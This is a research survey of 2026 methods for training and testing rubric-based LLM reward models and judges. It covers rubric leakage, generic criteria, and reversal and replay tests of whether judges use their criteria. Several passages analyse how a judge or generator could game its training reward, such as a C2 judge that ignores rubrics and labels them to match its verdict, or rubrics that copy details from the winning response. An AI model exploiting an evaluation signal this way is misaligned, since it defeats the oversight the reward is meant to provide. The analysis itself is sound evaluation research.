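A frozen judge can't learn to apply a rubric better or to ignore it. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train both the rubric generator and the judge. Their method, Rubric-ARM, was published in February 2026, before *EvoLM*, and uses existing preference labels. It first trains two copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate synthetic rubrics and judgments, then alternates between two kinds of update.

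1. With the generator fixed, it writes one rubric per prompt. The judge reads the rubric and both responses in random order, and earns a reward for the right verdict and for addressing every criterion in its explanation.
2. With the judge fixed, the generator samples several rubrics from the prompt. Each rubric earns 1 if the judge then picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues compare this to expectation maximisation, a standard algorithm that alternates between inferring a model's hidden variables from the data and refitting the model. The analogy is loose, because a proper inference step would use the responses and the label, and this generator is given neither.

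Their objective has no KL term and rewards only correct verdicts. If the judge is right whatever the rubric, every rubric in the group gets a reward of 1, so GRPO gives the generator no signal and a generic rubric does as well as a specific one. The generator can learn only from pairs where the rubric's wording changes the verdict. These may become rarer as the judge improves, because the judge's accuracy reward doesn't require the rubric to influence the verdict. A strong decoder creates the same problem. The formatting reward makes the judge discuss the criteria but doesn't make it base its verdict on them.

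Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% over ten benchmark scores, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM, the model from *OpenRubrics* that learned by imitation alone. The reported ablations don't show how much of the gain came from better rubrics. Pairing the new judge with the old generator, or with no rubric, would separate the rubrics' contribution from the judge's. Updating the generator before the judge lowered the average to 72.4%, and dropping the formatting reward lowered it to 72.6%. Most of both losses came from the precise-instructions subset of RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to about 25%.

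Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of training order to noise in the generator's training signal. When the rubric is fixed, the judge's update varies only with its verdict, while the generator's update also varies with the rubrics it samples. They therefore recommend first training the judge to give more reliable verdicts. Their proof assumes that the generator's gradients are not much smaller than the judge's, which they consider plausible because both models write texts of similar length.

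In one of their examples, the generator writes criteria for a user who asks whether a thumb war is violent and cares about both physical and psychological violence. Two of the six criteria they print repeat these demands as hard rules. The other four cover accurate definitions, balanced analysis, logical reasoning and a respectful tone, and would suit almost any question about ethics. The judge chose correctly because the losing response discussed real wars and never mentioned thumb wars. As in the *OpenRubrics* examples, the deciding rule came straight from the prompt, and the generic principles had no visible effect on the choice.

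### Rationales for a preference already known

Wang and colleagues work with generated and edited images, where a good comparison may depend on small visual details. Even Gemini 3 Pro disagrees with human preferences on roughly 30% of pairs, so a model that explains its own choices will often argue for the wrong image. Wang and colleagues therefore deliberately show the model the human label. Their method, PARROT, turns about 80,000 labelled pairs into training data in three steps.

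1. A teacher, Qwen3-VL-32B, receives the user's request, both images and a hint that states the human preference. It compares the images on up to four aspects, such as faithfulness to the request and visual quality. For each aspect it writes a justification, two scores from 1 to 4 and the name of the winner.
2. The teacher reads the finished rationale without the hint and says which image is better. The method keeps the rationale if the answer matches the label, which happens about 72% of the time.
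3. A smaller student, Qwen3-VL-8B, learns to write the remaining rationales and the verdict without the hint.

The rationale is closer to a critique than a criterion, because the designers fix the aspects and their scoring levels in advance. It is more open to leakage than the other texts discussed here, because it must state a winner under each aspect.

The filter makes this stronger. In the formula, the teacher rereads the images along with the rationale, but the prompt in the appendix contains only the request and the rationale. That makes the filter an explanation-only predictor like the one Hase and colleagues used to detect leakage, except that here a rationale has to leak the label to pass. The filter can remove rationales that contradict the label, but not an invented flaw in the losing image, although Wang and colleagues say that it removes hallucinations. If the label favours A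 and the teacher wrongly writes that image B has distorted text, the rationale passes.

The KL term doesn't correct this. In the derivation, it measures how far the teacher's rationales are from what the student would write. The teacher's output is already fixed by the third step, so training can lower the KL only by changing the student through ordinary supervised learning. The loss sums the errors on the rationale and the verdict without weighting them separately. It penalises the student for whatever it can't predict from the images, including the label, but doesn't penalise the teacher for relying on the label.

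The student has no label to copy at test time, so it needs to have learned to judge responses, not just to write convincing explanations. Its accuracy is encouraging. The table shows three of the five benchmark scores.

| Accuracy (%) | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text to image | EditReward-Bench | GenAI-Bench, editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B model | 59.4 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Student without label hints or filter | 57.4 | 56.8 | 62.8 |
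| Student with PARROT | 64.2 | 66.2 | 80.1 |
| 32B teacher | 64.1 | 64.2 | 76.3 |

Imitation alone would hardly explain why the student matched or beat its teacher on all five scores, so the labels must have added information. But plain distillation, the comparison, removes both the hint and the filter, and so all access to the labels. We can't tell from it whether the rationales helped or the student simply learned from the 80,000 labels. A better control would be a student trained on the same labels without rationales, or with rationales from other pairs. The baseline may also be weak, since plain distillation left the student slightly worse than the untrained model on one benchmark.

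Using the critiques to improve images gives better evidence that they have content. The student criticises an image and rewrites the request, and the image model tries again. A critique that only named a winner couldn't indicate what to change. On PICA-Bench, which tests whether edits obey physics, this process raised the image model Qwen-Image-Edit from 49.7 to 55.7 points, while a tool that rewrites requests without seeing the first image raised it only to 51.0. Another image model, Flux.1 Kontext, rose from 41.1 to 48.1 with the critiques and to 45.3 with the tool. The critiques therefore seem to identify real faults at least some of the time.

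For reinforcement learning, the student has to score single images. The teacher rates each image separately, but it receives the approved comparison as a reference and is told to score as if by its own judgment. The label may therefore affect the ratings indirectly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a rating may still depend on the other image. Training with the resulting reward raised the image generator FLUX.1-dev from 61.0 to 70.3 on a text-to-image benchmark, compared with 66.5 when the untrained 32B model gave the scores. They also argue that reasoning before scoring makes the reward harder to exploit. Their training curves fit that view but don't show that the scores depend on the reasons.

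### Scoring a rubric by how far it moves the judge

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured how much a rubric changes the probability a judge gives to the correct label, as well as whether its verdict is right. They first trained judges on 5,000 pairs without rubrics, then gave each judge one rubric written by its untrained base model. For most rubrics, the change in probability was close to zero.

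Either the rubrics were generic or the judges ignored them. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics for each pair and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. They selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad rubric (1 or 2). The pairs come from the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style.

| Judge accuracy on 300 pairs (%) | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
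|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random rubric | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Bad rubric | 39.6 | 49.3 |
| Good rubric | 58.5 | 74.7 |

The judges responded to the rubrics' content, so the rubrics were the limiting factor. The table is weaker evidence that the good rubrics were sound standards. GPT-5 rated them partly on how well they distinguished the preferred response from the rejected one, and the generator had seen both responses, though not the label. A rubric could therefore get a high rating because the generator had guessed which response was preferred and written criteria to favor it.

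*C2* turns the same measurement into training data. For a rubric $z$ and the opposite label $\bar{l}$, the judge's margin is

$$m(z) = \log p(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, z) - \log p(\bar{l} \mid x, y_A, y_B, z)$$

and $m_\emptyset$ is the margin without a rubric. A rubric counts as helpful if $m(z) > \max(0, m_\emptyset)$ and as misleading if $m(z) < \min(0, m_\emptyset)$. It has to produce the right verdict and also improve on the judge's own margin. From 16 sampled rubrics per pair, the method keeps the one with the highest margin and the one with the lowest. The table applies these rules to the jumper pair, for a judge that leans towards the wrong answer.

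| Invented figures | Probability of the correct label | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 40% | −0.41 | |
| "Be clear and helpful" | 42% | −0.32 | Neither |
| Safe for wool | 80% | 1.39 | Helpful |
| Mentions a folded tea towel | 99% | 4.60 | Helpful, highest margin |
| Gives complete, numbered steps | 20% | −1.39 | Misleading |

Comparing with the unaided judge works well against generic criteria. But like the consistency filter, it lets copied details through, and here the tea towel even scores higher than the real standard. The generator doesn't know the label, but it may copy a detail from the winner by chance, and choosing the best of 16 samples favors those copies. That choice can carry up to 4 bits, while the label contains only one.

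The generator then learns from these contrasts by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the helpful text more likely and the misleading text less likely. A coefficient of 0.1 keeps the generator near the starting model, but this value isn't comparable with the KL weight in *EvoLM* because the two methods use different losses.

Kawabata and Sugawara examined 80 rubrics from the Qwen3-8B base model and 80 from the trained generator without knowing which was which. The share of ambiguous rubrics, which rely only on abstract questions such as whether an answer is accurate, fell from 33.8% to 5.0%. The share with irrelevant criteria fell from 26.3% to 12.5%, and the share with no errors rose from 35.0% to 52.5%. The drop in ambiguity is far too large to be due to chance and is the most direct evidence from these four methods that training can make rubrics less generic.

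Over-constrained rubrics, which demand something beyond the prompt, rose from 10 (12.5%) to 15 (18.8%). A rubric with the copied tea towel would fall into this group. An increase this small could be due to chance, but one would expect it when rubrics are selected for the largest margin on their own pair.

### A judge that may discard the rubric

The other half of *C2* is the judge, which trains on some pairs without a rubric, some with a helpful one and some with a misleading one. When there is a rubric, the judge has to label it helpful or misleading before giving a verdict, and GRPO rewards both the label (weight 0.3) and the verdict (weight 0.6). In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and asks the judge again without one.

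With Qwen3-8B, *C2* averaged 78.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained without rubrics and 75.6% for that judge with rubrics from the untrained model. With Tulu3-8B, the scores were 58.3%, 55.0% and 52.8%, so rubrics from the untrained model lowered the judge's score. *C2* generates more than twice as much text, but it still led by about two points when the judge without rubrics used the same amount of computation by taking extra votes. On three of the benchmarks, the Qwen3-8B version averaged 83.5%. This fell to 82.0% with an untrained rubric generator, 81.2% with an ordinary judge, and 80.7% when training left out misleading rubrics.

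The option to discard protects against bad rubrics. Kawabata and Sugawara lowered the share of good rubrics for the same 300 pairs from 90% to 10%. The ordinary Qwen3-8B judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while *C2*'s fell only from 76% to 70%.

But a judge that ignored every rubric would be even more stable, and the training reward allows this. A rubric counts as misleading if it pushed the base model towards the wrong label, so the judge can do well by deciding which response is better without using the rubric, then calling the rubric helpful whenever it agrees with that verdict. When the verdict is right, the judge earns both rewards, even though the rubric had no influence on the verdict and the assessment only repeats it.

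The results for Tulu3-8B suggest that this happens in part. With 90% good rubrics, *C2* scored 51%, while the ordinary judge scored 53% with the same rubrics and 50.3% with none. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that weaker models may reject useful rubrics. With 90% bad rubrics, the *C2* judge based on Qwen3-8B still scored 70%, well above the ordinary judge's 61% with no rubrics. It may be good at picking out the few useful rubrics, or its training may have made it a better judge even without rubrics. Testing it with no rubrics would help to decide between these explanations, as would counting how often it discards good and bad ones.

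The safeguard also helps less when better rubrics are available. With rubrics from Qwen3-32B and no option to discard them, the ordinary Tulu3-8B judge averaged 70.4% on the four benchmarks, 12 points above *C2*. That gain may not come from better standards, because Qwen3-32B was given both responses and its rubrics may have revealed which one it picked.

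## Summer and autumn 2026: Testing whether judges use the criteria

A trained judge can pick the better response first and refer to its rubric afterwards, and its accuracy won't reveal this. In 2026 several groups tested judges more directly by changing the criterion or the response and checking whether the verdict changed too. Their results seem to conflict at first. One judge mostly kept its verdict when researchers reversed the criterion, while another shifted strongly when they rewrote a single item of its rubric.

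### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

The rubric-only classifier in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* follows the design of the explanation-only predictor behind Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged whether answers from four small models met each of about 43,000 criteria that clinicians had written for HealthBench. A second model, PubMedBERT, then learned to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer.

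One verdict was much more common than the other (up to 89% of verdicts), so plain accuracy means little. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "met" and on "not met", is 50% for a classifier that always gives the same verdict. PubMedBERT's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the answers. The result also held on rubrics for non-medical research questions, though the test there was weaker. The exact figures are doubtful, however, because the cross-validation averages and the held-out results agree to three decimals in all 20 reported cases, which is very unlikely for separate estimates.

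The same pattern could appear without any fault in the judge if some criteria are harder to meet than others. As an invented example, suppose 90% of answers meet the easy half of the criteria and only 20% meet the hard half. Even if the judge is always right, a classifier that predicts "met" for the easy criteria and "not met" for the hard ones will match 85% of its verdicts. The researchers found that criteria with negative verdicts were longer on average and more often contained words such as "not" and "should". Longer criteria may ask for more. If clinicians' own verdicts were just as predictable from the text, difficulty would be the better explanation. The researchers acknowledge this alternative and ran two reversal tests to address it.

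### Reversing the answer, then the criterion

For the first test, Mistral-7B wrote two answers to each of 500 HealthBench conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it. The researchers inspected the answers, and the same Qwen judge assessed each one separately. In 186 of the 493 usable pairs (37.7%), the judge passed the answer meant to satisfy the criterion and failed the other. It gave both answers the same verdict in 219 pairs and reversed the intended verdicts in 88.

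Of the 986 individual verdicts, 591 (60%) were right, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that is right 60% of the time on each answer independently would get both right in 36% of pairs, so the observed 37.7% is about what one would expect from a judge that can barely apply the criteria. In 88 pairs, the judge got the verdicts the wrong way round, so it wasn't just repeating a fixed verdict for each criterion. Some of these reversals may be noise, since the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, where the same input can produce different outputs. Others may have happened because Mistral-7B didn't do what it was asked when writing the answers.

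The second test kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion, much as the swap test on user vectors reversed a user's labels. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria for 1,000 conversations, and the answers came from Gemma and Llama.

| Verdicts on the original and the reversed criterion (%) | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One met, the other not | 16.8 | 32.2 |
| Both met | 0.8 | 3.1 |
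| Neither met | 82.4 | 64.7 |

If the two criteria are exact opposites, every answer should meet one and fail the other, so the judge's two verdicts should always differ. They differed far less often than that. Even unrelated verdicts would have differed in 17.0% and 32.7% of cases, given how often the judge passed each version of the criteria. The verdicts therefore show no sign that the judge treated the two versions as opposites.

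The reversed criteria may partly explain this result. If the original criterion is "recommends seeing a doctor within a day" and the reversed one is "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that never mentions doctors fails both, and the judge is right to keep its verdict. Loose opposites like these could explain many of the cases in which neither criterion was met, but not those in which both were. The researchers checked the criteria by hand, but they didn't use paraphrased criteria as a control, which would have shown how often the verdict changes when the meaning doesn't. They also tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters, on material written by another model of that size. Their results are a good reason not to trust this judge with these criteria, but they are weak evidence about stronger judges.

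### Verdicts that should change and verdicts that shouldn't

A judge that never changes its verdict would pass any test of consistency, and one that always changes it would pass any reversal test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure both. They borrow the idea of construct validity from psychology, where it means that a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. If $J(x)$ is the verdict on text $x$ and $T$ is an edit, their two conditions are high values of

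$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \;\text{ for edits that leave the correct verdict unchanged},$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \ne J(Tx)\big) \;\text{ for edits that change it.}$$

A judge with a fixed verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$. Neither value limits the other, so a high $S$ is no evidence of a high $R$.

The criterion is always whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. One kind of edit widens the scope of a sentence, for example by changing "the method may improve performance in this basin" to cover all basins. Another makes the claim stronger, for example by dropping "may" or adding "substantially". Harmless edits change the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. After three people independently judged whether each edit made the sentence claim too much, 246 edits that did and 96 harmless ones remained. Chen and colleagues dropped padding and elaboration, two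 other kinds of edit meant to be harmless, because the annotators couldn't agree that they were.

Each judge gave a graded score. The researchers chose the cut-offs for turning scores into verdicts so that every judge kept at least 90% of its verdicts after harmless edits.

| Judge | Verdict kept after harmless edit (%) | Verdict changed after wider scope (%) | Verdict changed after stronger claim (%) | Same score when asked again (%) |
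|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7 | 62.9 | 50.0 | 41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 90.6 | 47.4 | 42.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 96.8 | 47.4 | 34.9 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95.8 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6 | 36.2 | 14.0 | 68 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9 | 23.9 | 10.7 | 98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 97 |

On average, the judges kept 94.5% of their verdicts after harmless edits but changed only 31.9% after edits that should have changed them. The harmless edits, a control that the HealthBench tests lacked, changed about 5.5% of verdicts, so noise can't account for most of the 31.9%. All seven judges detected a wider scope more often than a stronger claim, although the difference was negligible for Llama 4 Scout.

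The judges are small or fast models, much weaker than the strongest available in 2026, and some of the missed changes may be due to how they grade. Only two cut-offs were usable for GLM 4.7 Flash, so it may have detected changes that didn't show up in its verdicts. The edits are also much smaller than those in the HealthBench tests, so a judge could follow a criterion when one response plainly violates it and still miss a deleted "may". According to the abstract, the two kinds of overclaiming react in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate, but according to the main text that experiment has not yet been run.

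Chen and colleagues also examined the labels by which researchers usually score judges. They trained simple predictors on the length of a response, on counts of features such as punctuation and hedging words, or on short sequences of characters. Given two responses, the best of these predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. It matched 62.4% of the labels in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 54.7% in RM-Bench, which deliberately varies the style of each answer. (The 55% to 67% that the abstract gives for five datasets comes from these four, because the fifth has no pairs.)

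The preferred answers in RewardBench were kept short to try to remove the advantage of long ones, so always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time. This complicates every comparison of a judge with and without criteria on such data, because a rubric that only makes the judge dislike long answers could raise its accuracy by several points, as may have happened on RubricBench. The predictor based on character sequences uses some content, since the sequences contain pieces of words, but its accuracy is still a better baseline than 50%.

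### Editing one criterion and replaying the judgment

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, describe a judge that does respond to its criteria. They built LatentGRM from Qwen3-8B and trained it on 35,612 examples from *OpenRubrics*, in which a judge works through a rubric item by item before choosing a response. LatentGRM replaces the written evaluation with a sequence of about 64 to 79 vectors, which is about a ninth as long, and then gives a verdict. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of ten likely words, and the model takes each one as input before producing the next.

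For 398 pairs from RewardBench, another model, GLM-5.2, paraphrased one criterion and also wrote a version with a changed meaning that favoured a particular response. In one pair, the prompt is a question about who created Superman. Response A gives a paragraph of history and Response B a single sentence. The original criterion is that the answer should be concise, and the edited one is that it should include details beyond the minimum, which favours A. A second call to GLM-5.2 checked each edit and named the response that benefited. Yuan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which both calls agreed, and neither call received the benchmark's labels or LatentGRM's verdicts.

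They measured the log-odds of the favoured response $b$ against the other response $\bar{b}$. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the rubric in the prompt and $Z$ for the vectors,

$$D(\mathcal{R}, Z) = \log p(b \mid \mathcal{R}, Z) - \log p(\bar{b} \mid \mathcal{R}, Z)$$

Let $\mathcal{R}_0$ be the original rubric and $\mathcal{R}_c$ the edited one, and let $Z_0$ and $Z_c$ be the vectors that the judge produces under each. Editing the criterion shifted the log-odds by

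$$D(\mathcal{R}_c, Z_c) - D(\mathcal{R}_0, Z_0) = 4.58$$

on average. A shift of that size would move a judge from 50% to 99%. The paraphrase had a much smaller effect, so LatentGRM was responding to the meaning of the criterion.

The effect could have come directly from the prompt, without the vectors playing any part. Yuan and colleagues therefore left the original rubric in the prompt and replayed the vectors that the judge had produced under the edited one:

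$$D(\mathcal{R}_0, Z_c) - D(\mathcal{R}_0, Z_0) = 2.75$$

The vectors alone thus produced a shift 60% as large as the full one. The remaining 40% doesn't cleanly measure the prompt's direct effect, because the rubric in the prompt contradicts the vectors during the replay.

The replay shows that the vectors influence the verdict, but it does not show what they contain. The written evaluations in the training data end with a justification that usually identifies the better response, so the later vectors may only encode the winner. The replayed vectors had little effect at first and more as Yuan and colleagues supplied more of the sequence. This is consistent with later vectors encoding the winner, but also with a judge that gradually adds up its assessments. Another model could translate vectors back into text and recover almost perfectly whether each criterion was met, but those vectors came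 from an encoder that had read the written evaluations, so the judge's own vectors may contain less information.

Accuracy doesn't clearly show whether judges use the criteria either. Yuan and colleagues trained a third judge on the same data to read the rubric and give a verdict immediately. Over four benchmark subsets, with five votes per pair, it averaged 71.8%, compared with 72.1% for a judge that wrote out its evaluation and 73.5% for LatentGRM. Working through the criteria helped mainly on the difficult chat pairs. Applying the criterion edits to the judge with no evaluation step would show whether it follows its rubric just as closely.

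### Why one judge moved and the other didn't

The most obvious difference is that LatentGRM was trained on thousands of evaluations that refer to each criterion in turn, whereas the HealthBench judge was a general-purpose model. The tasks also differ. LatentGRM compares two responses, so an edited criterion can favour one of them even if neither fully meets it. The HealthBench judge assesses one answer at a time, and an answer that doesn't address a criterion's subject can fail both the criterion and its reversal. Yuan and colleagues also selected edits that clearly favoured one response, which makes their test easier to pass.

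The two measures could disagree even for the same judge and the same edits. Suppose a judge gives Response B a probability of 99.9%, or log-odds of 6.9. A shift of 4.58 towards Response A lowers that probability to 91%, so the verdict is still B. This would be a failure in a test that counts changed verdicts, but a large effect in one that measures log-odds. Yuan and colleagues report only the change in log-odds here, so readers can't tell how many of the 398 verdicts changed. Reporting both measures for the same judge would make the two studies much easier to compare.

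The choice of measure matters for training a reward model, because a reward based on the judge's probabilities would reflect the fall from 99.9% to 91%, but one based on the verdict alone wouldn't.

In *C2*, judges became more accurate with good rubrics and less accurate with bad ones, which also suggests that models of 8 billion parameters can use criteria that are relevant to the pair being compared. The HealthBench result is therefore better read as a warning about a particular judge and setting than as evidence that judges generally ignore criteria.

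### Conflicts that the rubric doesn't settle

A judge may apply every criterion correctly and still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose a rubric for the jumper question requires an answer to be safe for wool and complete, and one response is only safe while the other is only complete. If safety has weight $w$ and completeness $1-w$, the safe answer leads by $w - (1-w) = 2w - 1$. If $w$ can be anything from 0 to 1, this lead can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the rubric doesn't determine a winner. If safety must count for at least 60%, the lead is at least 0.2 and the safe answer wins under every permitted weighting. The words "this outranks completeness" in the original wool criterion also ensure that the safe answer wins.

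Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call a verdict supported only if every permitted weighting of the criteria favours the same response. To test whether judges respect this limit, they withheld the responses and gave six open-weight judges, running without a reasoning mode, a list showing which response was ahead on each of five criteria. The instructions told the judges to name a winner only if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and to report any conflict as undetermined. The instructions also banned weights and majority voting.

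All six judges were right on every list without a conflict. On the 1,345 lists with a conflict, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two responses. Across the judges, there were 577 cases in which a judge chose the same response in both orders, and in every one it chose the response that was ahead on more criteria, as the banned majority rule would. But most of the unsupported verdicts weren't this consistent. GLM-4-9B, the worst of the six, chose the same response both times for 176 lists and the same position both times for 766.

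Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. In a separate test on every possible combination of five results, three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. A more realistic test gave GPT-6.1-sol the actual responses and didn't specify how to handle conflicts. The model named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations and stated no assumption about the trade-off in 119 of those. When given the explicit rule, it never named a winner. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

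Naming a winner isn't necessarily a mistake when the instructions leave the trade-off open, and most training methods for reward models require one. But it limits what an audit can find, because someone who reads the rubric and approves each criterion hasn't seen the priority that decided the case. Clifford and colleagues had similarly found that different executors reached different verdicts when they applied the same principles.

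Human ratings suggest how often this happens. In HUMAINE, people rated pairs of chatbots on four criteria and chose an overall winner. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one chatbot was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, so no trade-off was needed. Restricting each criterion's weight to between 20% and 40% settled another 2.5%. The result contradicted the person's overall choice in 3.9% of these additional comparisons, compared with 0.9% of those that needed no trade-off.

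Assessing whether a response meets a criterion can cause much more disagreement than weighing criteria against each other. In another dataset, MultiPref, four people rated each pair of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues tested the same no-conflict rule on 2,707 comparisons. With one person's ratings, the rule contradicted that person's overall preference only 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% with the average ratings of the other three people. The 0.6% may be too low, since people may adjust their ratings to fit the response they already prefer. Still, a judge that applies a perfectly clear rubric will often disagree with a particular user because it assesses the responses differently.

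### Comparing rubrics across prompts

The easiest way to recognise a generator that writes nearly the same rubric for everything is to compare its rubrics with one another. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine whether their rubrics are stable, varied and suited to the type of request. Their reward model evaluates pairs of generated or edited images. For each request, it writes a rubric, usually with three or four weighted dimensions, then scores both images on each.

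The training does little to prevent generic rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro could see the human label when it wrote the training examples, and a consistency filter removed those whose weighted scores favoured the wrong image. Since the same model wrote the rubric and assigned the scores, it could have made almost any rubric agree with the label. The second stage of training fixes the rubric and rewards only the scores, so it does not reward the generator for writing a more informative one.

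A cross-prompt test turns each rubric into a vector and compares the average similarity for three kinds of pairs: rubrics for the same prompt, rubrics for different prompts of the same type, and rubrics for prompts of different types. To use invented figures, averages of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 would suggest that the generator adapts its criteria to the task, while 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 would mean that it hardly does.

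Low similarity between rubrics for different types is weaker evidence than it seems, because a generator can fill a standard rubric with words from the prompt. "Be clear about wool" will then look different from "be clear about tax". Details copied from a winning response make rubrics look even more distinctive. The types may also overlap, since about 95% of the text-to-image prompts in Kan and colleagues' training data have several type labels. High similarity isn't always a fault, because Auto-Rubric's general criteria improved some judges considerably.

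### What each test can detect

The table assumes held-out preference pairs with the responses in random order.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion only: predict the label from the criterion's text | Criteria that name the winner | Copied details, generic criteria and judges that ignore criteria. For verdicts on single answers, it confuses leakage with difficulty | Training a small classifier |
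| No criterion: let the judge decide unaided | Criteria that don't improve accuracy | Whether the criterion is generic or ignored, and whether a gain comes from something simple such as a dislike of long answers | One more run of the judge |
| Shuffled: give each pair a criterion written for another prompt | Whether the verdict depends on criteria specific to the prompt | Useful standards that apply to every prompt. Generic and ignored criteria look alike | One more run of the judge |
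| Reversed: invert the criterion or the response | Judges that ignore a criterion or can't apply it | Whether a failure is the judge's or comes from a poor reversal. Without harmless edits as a control, noise can pass for sensitivity | Writing and checking the reversals, and several runs of the judge |
| Replayed: insert reasoning produced under another criterion | Whether the judge's intermediate reasoning affects its verdict | Whether that reasoning contains the standard or only the conclusion | Edited criteria and a judge into which one can insert reasoning |
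| Cross-prompt similarity: compare rubrics for different prompts | Generators that write much the same rubric for everything | Leakage, copied details and anything the judge does | An embedding model and prompts sorted by type |

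## Late 2026: Writing criteria without the responses and checking each step

Shuffling or reversing a criterion can reveal that it is empty, but it doesn't show how to train a better model. In October 2026, Liu and Wang hid the responses and the label from the rubric generator (*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*). A month later, Chen, Zhao and colleagues let their model read both responses but checked its verdict on every criterion (*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*). Both groups found that training on the final choice alone can raise accuracy while the criteria, or the verdicts on them, get worse.

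### Rubrics from the instruction alone

Liu and Wang object to rubrics derived from particular responses, such as those in *OpenRubrics*. A generator that looks for differences between two responses tends to miss any requirement that both meet or both violate. If both answers to the jumper question are safe for wool but one is clearer, the comparison produces a rule about clarity and none about wool safety. The rubric then doesn't penalise a language model that later recommends bleach. A student trained on such rubrics may omit the same kinds of requirement, even when it writes its own rubrics from the prompt alone.

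The reward model, ReVeR, has a generator and a judge, both built from Qwen3.5-4B. The generator reads only the instruction. It reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding and how a response could look relevant but still fail. It then writes hard rules for explicit requirements and principles for qualities that a response can have to some degree. According to its prompt, a criterion should follow from the task, allow for quite different good answers and stay useful for unseen responses. The prompt also forbids putting the correct answer in the rubric unless the user supplied it. *EvoLM*'s generator often put the answer in its rubrics.

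The judge scores one response at a time and can run short Python programs to count words, find forbidden terms or check arithmetic. A hard rule gets 0 or 1 and a principle gets 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar{p}$, its total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so the response that meets more hard rules wins, and principles only break ties.

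In one test case, a user wants a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. Response A has 16 and Response B has 13. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM, which trains its generator and judge in alternation, wrote nearly the same rule about the letter, but their judges reached different verdicts. ReVeR's judge counted with a program and gave A 3.10 and B 2.00. Rubric-ARM's judge read the responses and chose B regardless of their order.

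### Accepting or rejecting finished outputs

Liu and Wang call their training method label-blind distillation. A teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a rubric from the instruction, then judges the preferred and rejected responses in separate runs, each without the other response. The teacher is never given the label. The students train only on examples where the preferred response scored strictly higher, which was true of 30,310 of 41,388 preference pairs (73.2%). In about three quarters of the remaining pairs, the rejected response scored higher. About a fifth were tied, and a few were invalid.

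Generating rubrics without the responses avoids most of the trouble with contrastive rubrics, which contain information that a student can't get from the prompt. A generator that hasn't seen the folded tea towel can mention it only by luck. Selection adds back a little of this information, because which rubrics survive depends on the responses and the label. With an acceptance rate of 73.2%, the selected rubrics can carry at most $\log_2(1/0.732) \approx 0.45$ bits about their pairs on average. In *C2*, choosing the best of 16 rubrics could add up to 4 bits.

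The test checks only whether the two totals are in the right order, so it misses other faults. Like the consistency filter, it accepts generic criteria such as "be clear and helpful". Wrong verdicts on individual criteria can also cancel out or have no effect on the order. In 17.2% of the judging runs in the training data, the teacher's program failed and the teacher had no second attempt, but the example was kept because the totals were still in the right order.

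Selection also seems to favour preferences that a language model already shares. The test kept 83.1% of the pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored the responses, but only 67.9% of those from HelpSteer3, where people chose the better response. Part of that gap could be because the HelpSteer3 pairs are harder. Liu and Wang say that the test mostly removes teacher judgments that contradict the human label. Some of those judgments will be errors, but others may involve preferences that nobody could infer from the instruction, and the students never learn from these.

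### Where the benchmark lead comes from

In Liu and Wang's results, ReVeR averaged 68.1% over eleven benchmark sets, against 66.3% for Rubric-ARM, whose models are twice as large. Further training of the generator raised ReVeR's average to 69.1%. ReVeR's lead over Rubric-ARM varies by type of task.

| Average accuracy (%) | Four instruction-following sets | Seven other sets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
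| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B, same procedure | 53.0 | 59.2 | 57.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 57.3 | 71.5 | 66.3 |
| ReVeR, distilled generator | 66.9 | 68.8 | 68.1 |
| ReVeR, generator trained further | 69.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| Teacher | 68.9 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

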